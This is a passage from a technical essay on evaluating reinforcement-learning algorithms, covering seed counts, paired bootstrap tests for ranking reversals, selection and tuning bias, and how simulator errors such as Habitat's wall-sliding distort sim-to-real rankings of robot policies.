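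|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 63 | 26 |
| One given order is right | 83% | 99% |
| Both orders are right | 69% | 98% |
| Both 95% intervals exclude zero, with the right signs | 2% | 41% |

With five seeds, the experiment gets both orders right and detects the reversal 69 per cent of the time. It gets one order wrong and misses the reversal 28 per cent of the time, and it gets both wrong and reports the opposite reversal 3 per cent of the time. These figures treat the errors as independent, which isn't quite right because both tests use the same policies, but a positive correlation can't lower the 69 per cent below 66.

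Demonstrating the reversal is much harder than observing it. Even 30 seeds would give two clear intervals less than half the time, and raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 58 seeds.

Adding seeds helps less when the nominal scores are close. Suppose that B is truly better in both conditions, by 10 points without the push and 60 with it. An experiment with five seeds would show A ahead without the push and behind with it 36 per cent of the time. With 30 seeds the figure is 35 per cent, because the extra runs make the perturbed order more certain while the nominal order is still often wrong. Reducing the chance of a wrong nominal order to 5 per cent would take about 540 seeds. REDQ's nominal lead over SAC on Hopper was even smaller relative to its spread.

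Real returns are often far from normal. Tanaka and Mahmood also ran PPO and SAC on 11 MuJoCo tasks, and a standard test found a significant departure from a normal distribution in about 68 per cent of all their PPO and SAC results. On one pendulum task, about 30 per cent of PPO's runs failed. If successful runs scored 800 and failed runs scored 0, the true average would be 560. A sample of five seeds would include no failures 17 per cent of the time, for an average of 800, and three or more failures 16 per cent of the time, for an average of 320 or less.

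Tanaka and Mahmood also warn against reading a confidence interval as a measure of this spread. The interval measures uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as runs accumulate, even when the runs vary as much as before. It is useful for comparing two algorithms' averages, but an engineer who can train only once needs to know the spread. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend measuring the spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which averaged 33 per cent of the possible range for PPO and 11 per cent for TD-MPC. They didn't perturb the trained policies, so the spread under perturbation could be larger or smaller.

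### Training runs and test episodes

Running more test episodes doesn't make up for having few training runs. If the standard deviation is σ_run between training runs and σ_ep between episodes of one policy, the average over n runs of m episodes each has variance

σ_run²/n + σ_ep²/(n·m).

If σ_run = 100 and σ_ep = 200, five runs of 20 episodes each give a standard error of 49 points, and one run of 100 episodes gives 102. A researcher who calculated the single run's standard error from its episodes alone would get 20.

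*TANDEM* (2026), which compares methods for training several agents together, tests one trained policy per method on 100 shared episodes and presents the results as conditional on that one random draw. Such a test can establish a reversal between two policies but not between the algorithms that produced them. The HalfCheetah reversal under altered motors, which probably rests on one policy per algorithm, has the same limitation.

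The effect of the training seed can also differ between methods on the same robot. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost physical arm, four training seeds of SmolVLA succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 trials after learning from 50 demonstrations. Four seeds of ACT differed no more than repeated tests of a single policy would. Diffusion Policy did worse with 100 demonstrations than its trend suggested, but two seeds were too few to tell whether this dip was due to chance.

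### A paired bootstrap for reversals

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between experiments by drawing new samples from the runs already collected. To test a reversal, the resampling should keep each policy's nominal and perturbed returns together:

1. Train each algorithm n times, test every policy in both conditions, and record its two average returns as a pair.
2. Draw n of A's pairs at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for B.
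3. From these samples, calculate A's lead without the perturbation, D₀, and with it, D_δ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the D₀ values form its interval, and likewise for D_δ.
5. Claim that B overtakes A only if the whole interval for D₀ is above zero and the whole interval for D_δ is below it.

If the intervals are accurate and the researchers named A, B and the perturbation beforehand, this rule leads to a false claim at most 2.5 per cent of the time.

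Pairing narrows the interval for the change in A's lead, D₀ − D_δ, because when a run happens to do well in both conditions, the subtraction partly cancels its effect. Pairing doesn't affect the separate intervals for D₀ and D_δ. In the example, if a policy's two returns have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the change in A's lead with five seeds is 63 points, compared with 89 if the returns are uncorrelated. An interval for the change that excludes zero shows that A loses more than B, but not that B overtakes A.

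Some studies also pair the algorithms by seed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives every variant the same 50 seeds, averages the 50 differences between matching runs, and computes intervals from 50,000 resamples. For that design, step 2 should draw seed numbers and keep each seed's four returns together. Pairing may help little with large neural networks. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran one algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable.

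Agarwal and colleagues argue that researchers should report intervals instead of single averages, and should report an interval for the difference when two algorithms' intervals overlap. On six Control Suite tasks without perturbations, most of the published algorithms they examined did not consistently rank above the algorithms they were said to improve on. Many nominal rankings were therefore too uncertain to establish that a ranking under perturbation reversed them.

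The bootstrap is unreliable with very small samples. Five runs allow only 126 different resamples per algorithm, and their averages vary about 11 per cent less than they should. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method against 200 runs of one algorithm on 26 Atari games. For a single game's average, the 95 per cent intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to 95 per cent coverage, and for many games 30 was not enough. For an average over all the games, 5 to 10 runs per game were enough if they resampled the runs separately within each game. A claim about Hopper alone therefore needs more runs per task than a claim about a large set of tasks.

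### Selected runs and unequal tuning

Reporting only the best run, as Hamed and colleagues did in their transfer tests, can create a reversal. Suppose algorithms A and B both average 700 points without a push, while A averages 400 and B averages 420 with one. Without a push, the standard deviation of returns is 150 for A and 50 for B, so the best of five runs will average about 874 for A and 758 for B. If returns with and without the push are unrelated across runs, the selected policies still average 400 and 420 under the push. A table of best runs would show A clearly first without the push and second with it, although A never had a higher average than B.

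Agarwal and colleagues argue that training N times and keeping the best policy is a different algorithm from training once, and that one set of N runs is only one trial of it. To evaluate it, researchers should repeat the whole procedure several times. They should also test each selected policy on new episodes, because its original score is probably partly due to luck.

The choice of scoring method can affect results more than the choice of algorithm. The CURL paper reported its method's highest score on Atari games from ten evaluations during training. Agarwal and colleagues scored CURL's baseline, DER, in the same way, and it did far better than CURL's published result. When both were scored in the usual way, the evidence strongly favoured DER.

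Unequal tuning has a similar effect. The published scores for another method, SUNRISE, came from the best of eight settings, chosen separately for each game. Agarwal and colleagues gave DER eight identical "settings" and again kept the best. This selection accounted for much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement over DER. In a robustness study, tuning A more than B on nominal return would inflate A's nominal score in the same way, and the part of that gain due to luck may not appear under perturbation. Both algorithms need the same tuning budget, and the final runs need new seeds.

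### Scales, floors and the choice of perturbation

Converting scores to a common scale can reverse the ranking of task averages even if no return changes. Suppose A scores 4,000 on one task and 1,000 on another, while B scores 3,000 and 1,500. If 5,000 points count as 100 per cent on both tasks, A averages 50 per cent and B averages 45 per cent. If 2,000 points count as 100 per cent on the second task instead, A averages 65 per cent and B averages 67.5 per cent. A study that used the first scale for nominal scores and the second for perturbed scores would report a reversal even if the perturbation had no effect on returns.

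The choice of average can also change the ranking. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis of 55 Atari games, some algorithms ranked differently by median than by interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs. A study should use the same scale and kind of average in both conditions, and show the result for each task.

When every algorithm scores near the floor of the scale, real differences between them disappear and their ranking can reverse by chance. If a push topples every robot immediately, the true gap under the push is close to zero and the sign of the observed gap is random. An algorithm with a real nominal lead would then seem to lose it in about half of all experiments, however many seeds they used. A low spread between runs does not rule this out, because runs that all fail have similar scores. For this reason, Tanaka and Mahmood left 27 of the 48 tasks out of their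 main comparison of spreads. On each of these, at least one algorithm scored below 200 out of 1,000 even in its 95th-percentile run. Perturbation studies could use a similar cut-off, or include a motionless or random controller to show where the floor is.

Researchers who try many perturbations and report the most striking reversal may be reporting one that arose by chance. Five algorithms form ten pairs, so four perturbations give 40 comparisons. If each comparison has a 2.5 per cent chance of a false reversal and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. Real comparisons share policies and are not independent, so this figure is only a guide. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the type and size of perturbation before testing, or by treating a surprising reversal as a hypothesis and testing it again with newly trained policies.

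### Two versions of Hopper

A reversal can pass all these checks and still provide no evidence about robustness. Voelcker and colleagues compared algorithms on two versions of the Hopper task, using 30 seeds per algorithm and 95 per cent intervals from 5,000 bootstrap resamples. The model-based methods MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC on the Gymnasium version but got no return on the DeepMind one.

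The lack of early termination in the DeepMind version was an obvious possible cause. A fallen Hopper stays on the ground without reward until the 1,000 steps are over, so an agent that has just started training rarely gets any reward to learn from. Voelcker and colleagues tested this explanation by removing early termination from the Gymnasium version. MBPO struggled, but SAC and ALM earned about as much as before. The missing termination may explain much of MBPO's failure, but it cannot by itself explain ALM's.

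Not all model-based methods fail on the DeepMind version. TD-MPC2 performs strongly there, according to its developers' results, and Voelcker and colleagues cite it as an exception. They didn't run it themselves because adapting it to the Gymnasium version might have required substantial changes.

Tuning may have contributed to the reversal, because SAC, MBPO and ALM were all originally tested on the Gymnasium version and Voelcker and colleagues kept the published settings throughout. But moderate tuning didn't make MBPO or ALM perform well on the DeepMind version.

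The pattern extends beyond Hopper. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind tasks, with six seeds per task. MBPO matched or beat SAC on the Gym tasks, but on six of the DeepMind tasks it never improved on a random policy. MBPO is SAC with extra training data from a learned model of the robot, so the extra data must have caused the failures. On the DeepMind Hopper tasks, the model's prediction errors were larger than the quantities it was predicting.

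Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that modern techniques could not close the gap. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) later traced the failures to two linked mechanisms, one being a mismatch in scale between the quantities the model learns to predict. Its proposed fix also restored the performance of two related algorithms. MBPO's low rank on the DeepMind tasks was therefore reproducible, but it was at least partly due to a correctable fault.

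The algorithms in all these experiments trained from scratch on each version of a task, so the changes in ranking show that the benchmark is unstable, not that any policy is fragile. A policy trained on the Gymnasium Hopper could not run on the DeepMind Hopper without modification, because it would have no command for the extra joint.

### Ranking by a lower confidence bound

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, a paper from the AAAI conference, propose a score that penalizes policies whose returns vary from one episode to the next:

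LCB(π) = average return − α · MAD.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between an episode's return and the policy's median return. The user chooses α, and setting it to zero gives the ordinary average. The study compared SAC and TD3 with evolution strategies (ES), which search by randomly changing a policy's parameters, and with R-ES, a version of ES that also rewards consistent returns. Each algorithm had ten seeds, and each policy ran for 256 episodes. The table shows results for Ant with random starting states.

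| Algorithm | MAD | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.70 | 7,269 | 3,646 |
| ES | 0.31 | 5,306 | 4,627 |
| R-ES | 0.11 | 5,156 | 4,865 |
| TD3 | 0.74 | 4,796 | 2,394 |

SAC falls from first to third and R-ES rises from third to first. But half of SAC's episodes were typically within 1.7 points of its median, which is negligible next to an average of 7,269. ES overtakes SAC only when α reaches about 1,400, which means a user would have to give up 1,400 points of average return to reduce the MAD by one point. With noise added to the motor commands, SAC's MAD was 119 and ES overtook it at an α of about 20, which is a more plausible preference but still a strong one.

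The lower confidence bound penalizes variation, not uncertainty about the result, so its penalty doesn't shrink as seeds or episodes accumulate. Despite its name, it is not the lower end of a confidence interval for an algorithm's average. Flageat and colleagues use separate bootstrap intervals for the uncertainty between seeds. The change of order in the table isn't a ranking reversal, because only the measure changed. Researchers could use the score to help detect a reversal if they fixed α beforehand and compared policies with and without a push.

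### What a study needs to report

A reader can check a claimed reversal only if the study provides the following:

- the number of training runs per algorithm, and both returns for every run, including the failures;
- intervals for the gap between the algorithms in each condition, calculated from training runs and not just from episodes;
- the tuning budget for each algorithm, and the rule for choosing which policies to report;
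- returns in their original units for each task, with a simple controller to mark the floor;
- every type and size of perturbation that the researchers tried, and which ones they chose in advance;
- whether the algorithms trained again under the changed conditions.

Few published comparisons come close to this standard. Hasselmann and colleagues' swarm experiment is one of the stronger ones because they tested ten controllers per method on each task and used a random walk as a low-performance baseline.

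## Telling exploitation of a simulator from ordinary specialisation

A reversal that passes these checks shows that a policy's lead depended on its training conditions, but not which conditions or why. The policy may suit the nominal physics well but have little margin, like the runner at the limit of a dry floor. It may also rely on a simulator error, such as a false contact, or on a sensor reading it doesn't need, as SAC did in Raffin and colleagues' tests. A policy with little margin requires training that includes the disturbance, a simulator error requires a better simulator, and reliance on an unneeded sensor may require only some noise on that sensor during training.

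### What each explanation predicts

In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting inaccuracies in the model. They treat several sources of inaccuracy separately. Simulators simplify contact, for example by treating it as a few points with approximate friction. They may also use the wrong values for mass or friction, and they advance the physics in finite time steps, which adds numerical error. An experimenter can change these one at a time, and the results will differ depending on which inaccuracy the policy exploits.

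| Test | Little margin | Simulator error | Unneeded sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change mass or friction | Return falls once the change uses up the margin | Return may fall, if the change disturbs the exploit | Little effect, unless the reading changes too |
| Change only the solver or time step | Little effect if both settings are accurate | Return falls | Little effect |
| Move to a second simulator with the same parameters | Return roughly holds | Return falls, unless both simulators share the error | Return holds if the reading is the same |
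| Correct the suspected error and retrain | Little change in score or motion | Lower score, or a different motion | Little change |
| Replace the reading with a constant and retrain | Lower score if the task needs the reading | Lower score if the task needs the reading | Return falls at first and recovers after retraining |
| Inspect the motion | Plausible contacts close to a physical limit | Overlapping bodies or unexplained speed | Normal motion until the reading changes |

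A strong push can't separate the first two columns, because it topples both kinds of policy. In terms of probabilities,

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | simulator error) / P(result | little margin).

Suppose a push topples 95 per cent of policies that exploit a simulator error and 95 per cent of those that have little margin. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a fall does not change the odds that a policy exploits an error. Now suppose that halving the time step lowers the return of 80 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. A drop in return then multiplies the odds by eight, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 89 per cent. These percentages are invented, and calculating the real ones requires policies whose weakness is already known.

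The predictions in the table are also less clear-cut in practice. A new solver changes the motion slightly, and that may be enough to make a policy with almost no margin fall, even if the policy wasn't exploiting simulator error. The experimenter can check for this by applying physical changes that alter the motion by a similar amount. If these have little effect on the policy and the solver change has a much larger one, exploitation of simulator error is the better explanation.

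To explain a ranking reversal, both algorithms need to be retrained in the corrected simulator. Suppose A scores 5,000 and B scores 4,500 before the correction. If they score 4,200 and 4,400 after retraining, A's lead came from the simulator error. If they score 4,950 and 4,450, A also found a better policy than B for the corrected physics, and its drop in performance under perturbation needs another explanation.

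### Changing the solver and nothing else

On the MuJoCo tasks, the time-step test should shorten the physics step without changing the time between commands, since that would be a different perturbation. Walker2d, for example, advances the physics by 0.002 seconds at a time and holds each command for four steps, or 0.008 seconds. If the physics step is halved, holding each command for eight steps keeps the time between commands the same. A gait that depends on real mechanics should keep its return as the steps shrink.

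The solver can distort locomotion. *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (2023) points out that some MuJoCo tasks use projected Gauss-Seidel, which computes the contact forces one after another. The order can make the left and right sides of a symmetrical body behave differently. Swapping the left and right legs in a policy's inputs and outputs and running it again could test for this without retraining. On a symmetrical body with a symmetrical solver, the average return should stay the same. A drop would mean that the policy depends on an asymmetry, though the test can't detect errors that affect both sides equally.

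*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, the robot-arm study in which repairs to the contact physics improved the ranking, contains the most complete solver test. In one episode, an arm places a can in a basket and lets go. The can's speed then jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one 4-millisecond physics step. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure. A can would have to fall about 25 metres to reach that speed. The study's software checks for such jumps by comparing an object's speed with what gravity and the robot's touch could explain.

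The software then replays the recorded motor commands from the start of the episode, with one solver parameter changed. Because the commands are the same, the policy cannot have caused a different outcome. The researchers traced the ejections to a fixed threshold in PhysX, the physics engine. Small pieces of the basket's thin wall fell below the threshold, and the engine calculated an overlap of about 2 centimetres where the objects did not touch. It then pushed them apart in one step. With a smaller threshold, one model succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89, and the ejections stopped.

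This error took points away from policies that had done the task correctly, so it isn't exploitation. It still affected the order of LingBot-VA and HyVLA on five container tasks. The study scored them in four ways, two of which limited how fast the engine separates overlapping objects.

| Scoring method | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| As the benchmark reports it | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Affected episodes replayed with the limit | 87.3% | 91.0% |
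| Affected episodes left out | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New episodes with the limit always on | 87.1% | 78.4% |

HyVLA leads by the first two methods and LingBot-VA by the last two. But the speed limit seems to have caused other problems. With it always on, success at placing an object in a basket fell from 87.5 to 50 per cent for LingBot-VA and from 95 to 45.5 per cent for HyVLA. A correction that disturbs the rest of the physics can produce a ranking no more trustworthy than the original. Repairing the threshold is the better test because it removes only the false contacts.

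Replaying recorded commands works for a brief event like this one. On a running robot, any change to the physics would soon make the recorded commands wrong for the body's position and motion, so the experimenter has to let the policy respond to the changed physics and then compare average returns.

### A second simulator

Different engines can simulate the same contact very differently. The robot-arm study also placed the can at 300 positions inside the basket, without a robot. PhysX threw the can out in 91 per cent of these placements, and MuJoCo, with its default settings, did so in 5 per cent. A policy that relies on how one engine simulates contact should therefore do worse in the other.

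However, a drop in the second simulator may come from that simulator's own errors. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) tested a policy for a four-legged robot with an arm in Isaac Gym and in MuJoCo. The robot followed the same 23-second sequence of walking and turning commands with its arm low, in the middle or high. Its heading oscillated in Isaac Gym, while its feet drifted in MuJoCo. The researchers could almost eliminate the slipping in MuJoCo by adjusting the contact settings, but they attribute the smoother motion to unrealistic grip, not to a more robust policy. In both simulators, tracking was worst with the arm low and best with it high, although the size of the errors differed.

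Choosing the second simulator by how accurately it predicts motion may not help much either. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained two policies in each of nine versions of a neural-network simulator that predicts how a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, will move, then ran the policies in a conventional physics model. The rank correlation between a simulator's prediction error over 100 steps and its policies' returns in the physics model was 0.23, with an interval from −0.87 to 0.81, which is too wide to settle the question.

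The same experiment does suggest that the training simulator mattered more than the seed. Both policies from each of three simulators walked, and neither policy from any of the other six did. If the six walking policies had been scattered at random among the 18, all nine pairs would match about 0.5 per cent of the time. But the simulators differed only in how far the researchers had compressed the network, so the result may not apply to simulators that differ in other ways.

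### Corrected errors in the locomotion tasks

The standard locomotion tasks have had several errors of their own. The clearest physical one was the unequal friction of Walker2d's feet, which the Farama Foundation corrected in version 5. The foundation notes that the right foot now slides less and needs more force to move, so a gait that dragged or pivoted on that foot would no longer work as well. Its announcement doesn't give returns before and after the change, so it doesn't show whether the error affected any ranking.

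Comparing published scores from versions 4 and 5 would not isolate the effect of the friction error, because version 5 also changed other things. It stopped giving the survival bonus on steps when the robot is no longer upright, which the Foundation says speeds up learning. It also began calculating a penalty for hard contacts that earlier versions had always set to zero. A controlled test would keep version 5 and load two bodies that differ only in the friction of the right foot. Researchers could train each algorithm on both bodies and test every policy on both. If one algorithm lost its lead only on the corrected body, the friction error would explain the lead.

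Another fault resembles a test for unneeded sensors, because it wrongly set contact-force readings to zero. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) reports that this happened when MuJoCo 2.0 was used with versions of the Gym task library up to at least 0.15.4, and warns that the resulting scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Policies trained with that combination could not have learned to depend on the contact-force readings. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) notes that many publications don't state the version they used, so readers often can't tell which scores are affected.

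### Navigation robots that slid along walls

The closest thing to the full experiment comes from indoor navigation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether a ranking in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, would hold on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot had to reach a point in a room using its camera and its known position. It could turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

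Kadian and colleagues set up a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements. They scanned each arrangement in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat, so that the robot and the simulated agent faced the same room. They tested nine models on five routes per arrangement, with three trials of each. This gave 405 runs in simulation and 405 on the robot, which took about 40 hours.

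All nine models were trained with a version of PPO for 500 million steps, in scans of other buildings. They differed in their visual input (colour images, measured depth, or depth estimated from the images) and in their simulator settings. Three were trained with Habitat's standard collision rule, under which an agent that hits a wall slides along it. The other six were trained with sliding turned off and random errors added to their movements.

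The main score was success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. Kadian and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the simulated and physical scores of the nine models.

With the settings from a 2019 navigation competition, which included sliding, the correlation between results in simulation and on the robot was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for the success rate. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. Nine of the 36 pairs of models changed order by SPL between simulation and the robot.

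The researchers found the cause by looking at the agents' paths. Some agents had learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them in simulation, but the real robot stopped on contact. Habitat's scoring made the problem worse by measuring each move as a straight line between its start and end, even if that line ran through a wall, so a slide could count as a shortcut.

Kadian and colleagues then disabled sliding in the test simulator and reran the same nine models without retraining them. The correlation rose to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. Assuming no exact ties, Kendall's τ rose from 0.50 to 0.72. The table lists the SPL scores in order of performance on the robot.

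| Input | Training | Robot | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | No sliding, full noise | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | No sliding, full noise | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Depth | Sliding, no noise | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Colour | Sliding, no noise | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth | No sliding, half noise | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | Sliding, no noise | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
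| Estimated depth | No sliding, half noise | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Colour | No sliding, full noise | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour | No sliding, half noise | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The estimated-depth model that trained with sliding shows the effect most clearly. It finished within a point of first place in the faulty simulator but sixth on the robot, and correcting the simulator moved it to sixth there too. Since the models and the movement noise in the test stayed the same, the better prediction of the robot results must have come from changing the collision rule.

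It is less clear how much the agents had learned to exploit sliding. Models trained without sliding also scored an average of 0.13 higher when the test allowed it, because they benefited from accidental collisions. Models trained with sliding gained an average of 0.20. In a larger test in furnished buildings, the gains were 0.17 for models trained without sliding and 0.27 for those trained with it. The difference is consistent with learned exploitation, but three models is a small sample.

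Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously on a real robot. But in their table, the three models trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the robot, while the other six averaged 0.55. The two groups also differed in movement noise, so this doesn't show that sliding is good for training. To isolate the effect of sliding, someone would have to retrain the same models with only the collision rule changed.

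The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only nine models. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.91 for the original SPL correlation and from about 0.50 to 0.97 for the corrected one. The researchers also chose the corrected settings from a grid of 22 because they gave the highest correlation on the same nine models, so the correlation might be lower for new models. However, disabling sliding has a physical justification, which makes it more credible than a setting found by search alone.

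*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) later found a similar contrast on robot-arm and robot-finger tasks. The same correlation was −0.475 for the standard benchmark and 0.895 for simulations that the researchers had built to resemble the physical set-up.

### Weighing a reversal by its size

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed a measure of disagreement that, unlike Kendall's τ, takes into account how far apart the swapped policies are. They built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for testing robot-arm policies that had trained on real data. Let R_i be policy i's success rate on the robot. For each pair,

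violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator and the robot order i and j differently, and 0 otherwise.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes each policy's worst violation and averages over the N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) · Σ_i max_j violation(i, j).

The mean maximum rank violation is 0 if every pair of policies has the same order in the simulator as on the robot. Li and colleagues report it beside the Pearson correlation, which penalizes a simulator that orders the policies correctly if its scores aren't linearly related to the robot's. The Pearson correlation can also swing widely when all the policies perform about equally well on the robot.

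The measure is about 0.11 with sliding and 0.04 without it, based on the rounded SPL scores of the nine navigation models. The largest violation with sliding was 0.20, between two models that scored 0.53 and 0.33 on the robot. Without sliding, the largest was 0.09. Disabling sliding therefore reduced the number of reversals and removed the most serious ones.

Li and colleagues tested six policies on three groups of tasks. The recommended version of SIMPLER gave an average MMRV of 0.056, while ranking the policies by how well they predicted recorded human commands gave 0.375. They also varied the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints. For picking up a can, the values that best reproduced real arm movements gave an MMRV of 0.031, and two less accurate settings gave 0.070 and 0.100. The policies stayed the same, but a known error in the dynamics made their ranking worse.

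Robot-arm researchers have since adopted the measure widely. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used it to test a video-generating model as a simulator for eight versions of a policy. *RoboArena* (2025) used it without a simulator, to compare ways of ranking policies on physical robots against a reference ranking from 4,284 test runs. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports it alongside Spearman's and Pearson's correlations. *H2RBench* calculates it separately for each task but pools 16 combinations of method and task for its correlations. A pooled correlation can be high simply because some tasks are harder than others in both settings.

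*DREAM* (2026) reports an MMRV of 0 (no ranking errors) for three policies on two tasks, although simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. With only three policies, a random order would be right one time in six on each task.

MMRV treats the physical success rates as exact, which limits what it can show about reversals. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the only violation came from a predicted tie between two policies that were one success apart on the robot. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) does not report MMRV because the physical trials gave a confident ordering of its two policies on only two of five tasks. A low MMRV can also mean that all the policies did about equally badly, as the nine neural methods did in the swarm experiment.

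### What a fixed benchmark is for

A flawed simulator can still be useful for comparing algorithms. Hopper with the wrong friction is still a well-defined problem, and an algorithm that finds a higher return on it has solved that problem better. Kadian and colleagues similarly describe the sliding exploit as in one way a sign of success, because the agents were maximizing their reward. On this view, a benchmark compares optimisers, and what the winning motion looks like doesn't matter.

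Speed and repeatability also favour fixed tasks. Kadian and colleagues' simulated runs took under a minute, compared with 40 hours on the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues add that simulation can repeat an experiment exactly, while a physical robot cannot. If researchers corrected every flaw as they found it, they could no longer compare new algorithms with old ones, which is a reason to give corrected tasks a new version number and to report it.

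The objection is that readers take the scores as evidence of skill at control. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) concluded from their own work with physical robots that much research on games and simulated control does not connect with the constraints of learning in real environments. A benchmark supplies the reward and returns the robot to its starting position after every episode. On a physical robot, someone has to build a way to measure success from camera images and reset the scene. An algorithm's rank on Hopper doesn't measure how well it copes without a supplied reward and automatic resets.

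Ibarz and colleagues also describe exploitation of a learned model rather than a hand-written simulator. In one of their projects, a robot learned to predict what its camera would see and used those predictions to plan its movements. The planner sometimes exploited errors in the model, which made performance inconsistent.

Simulated training can still produce real skill. Aljalbout and colleagues cite four-legged robots that learned in simulation to cross difficult terrain, and drones that beat human champions in races. But those projects checked their policies on hardware, and the survey recommends adjusting the simulator and retraining after such checks. The argument for fixed benchmarks supports using them to compare optimisers, but not to rank controllers. Anyone who uses benchmark results to rank controllers has to test whether the ranking holds. Some tests, such as using a smaller time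 step or a corrected contact, need only the finished policies and a few more simulated episodes.
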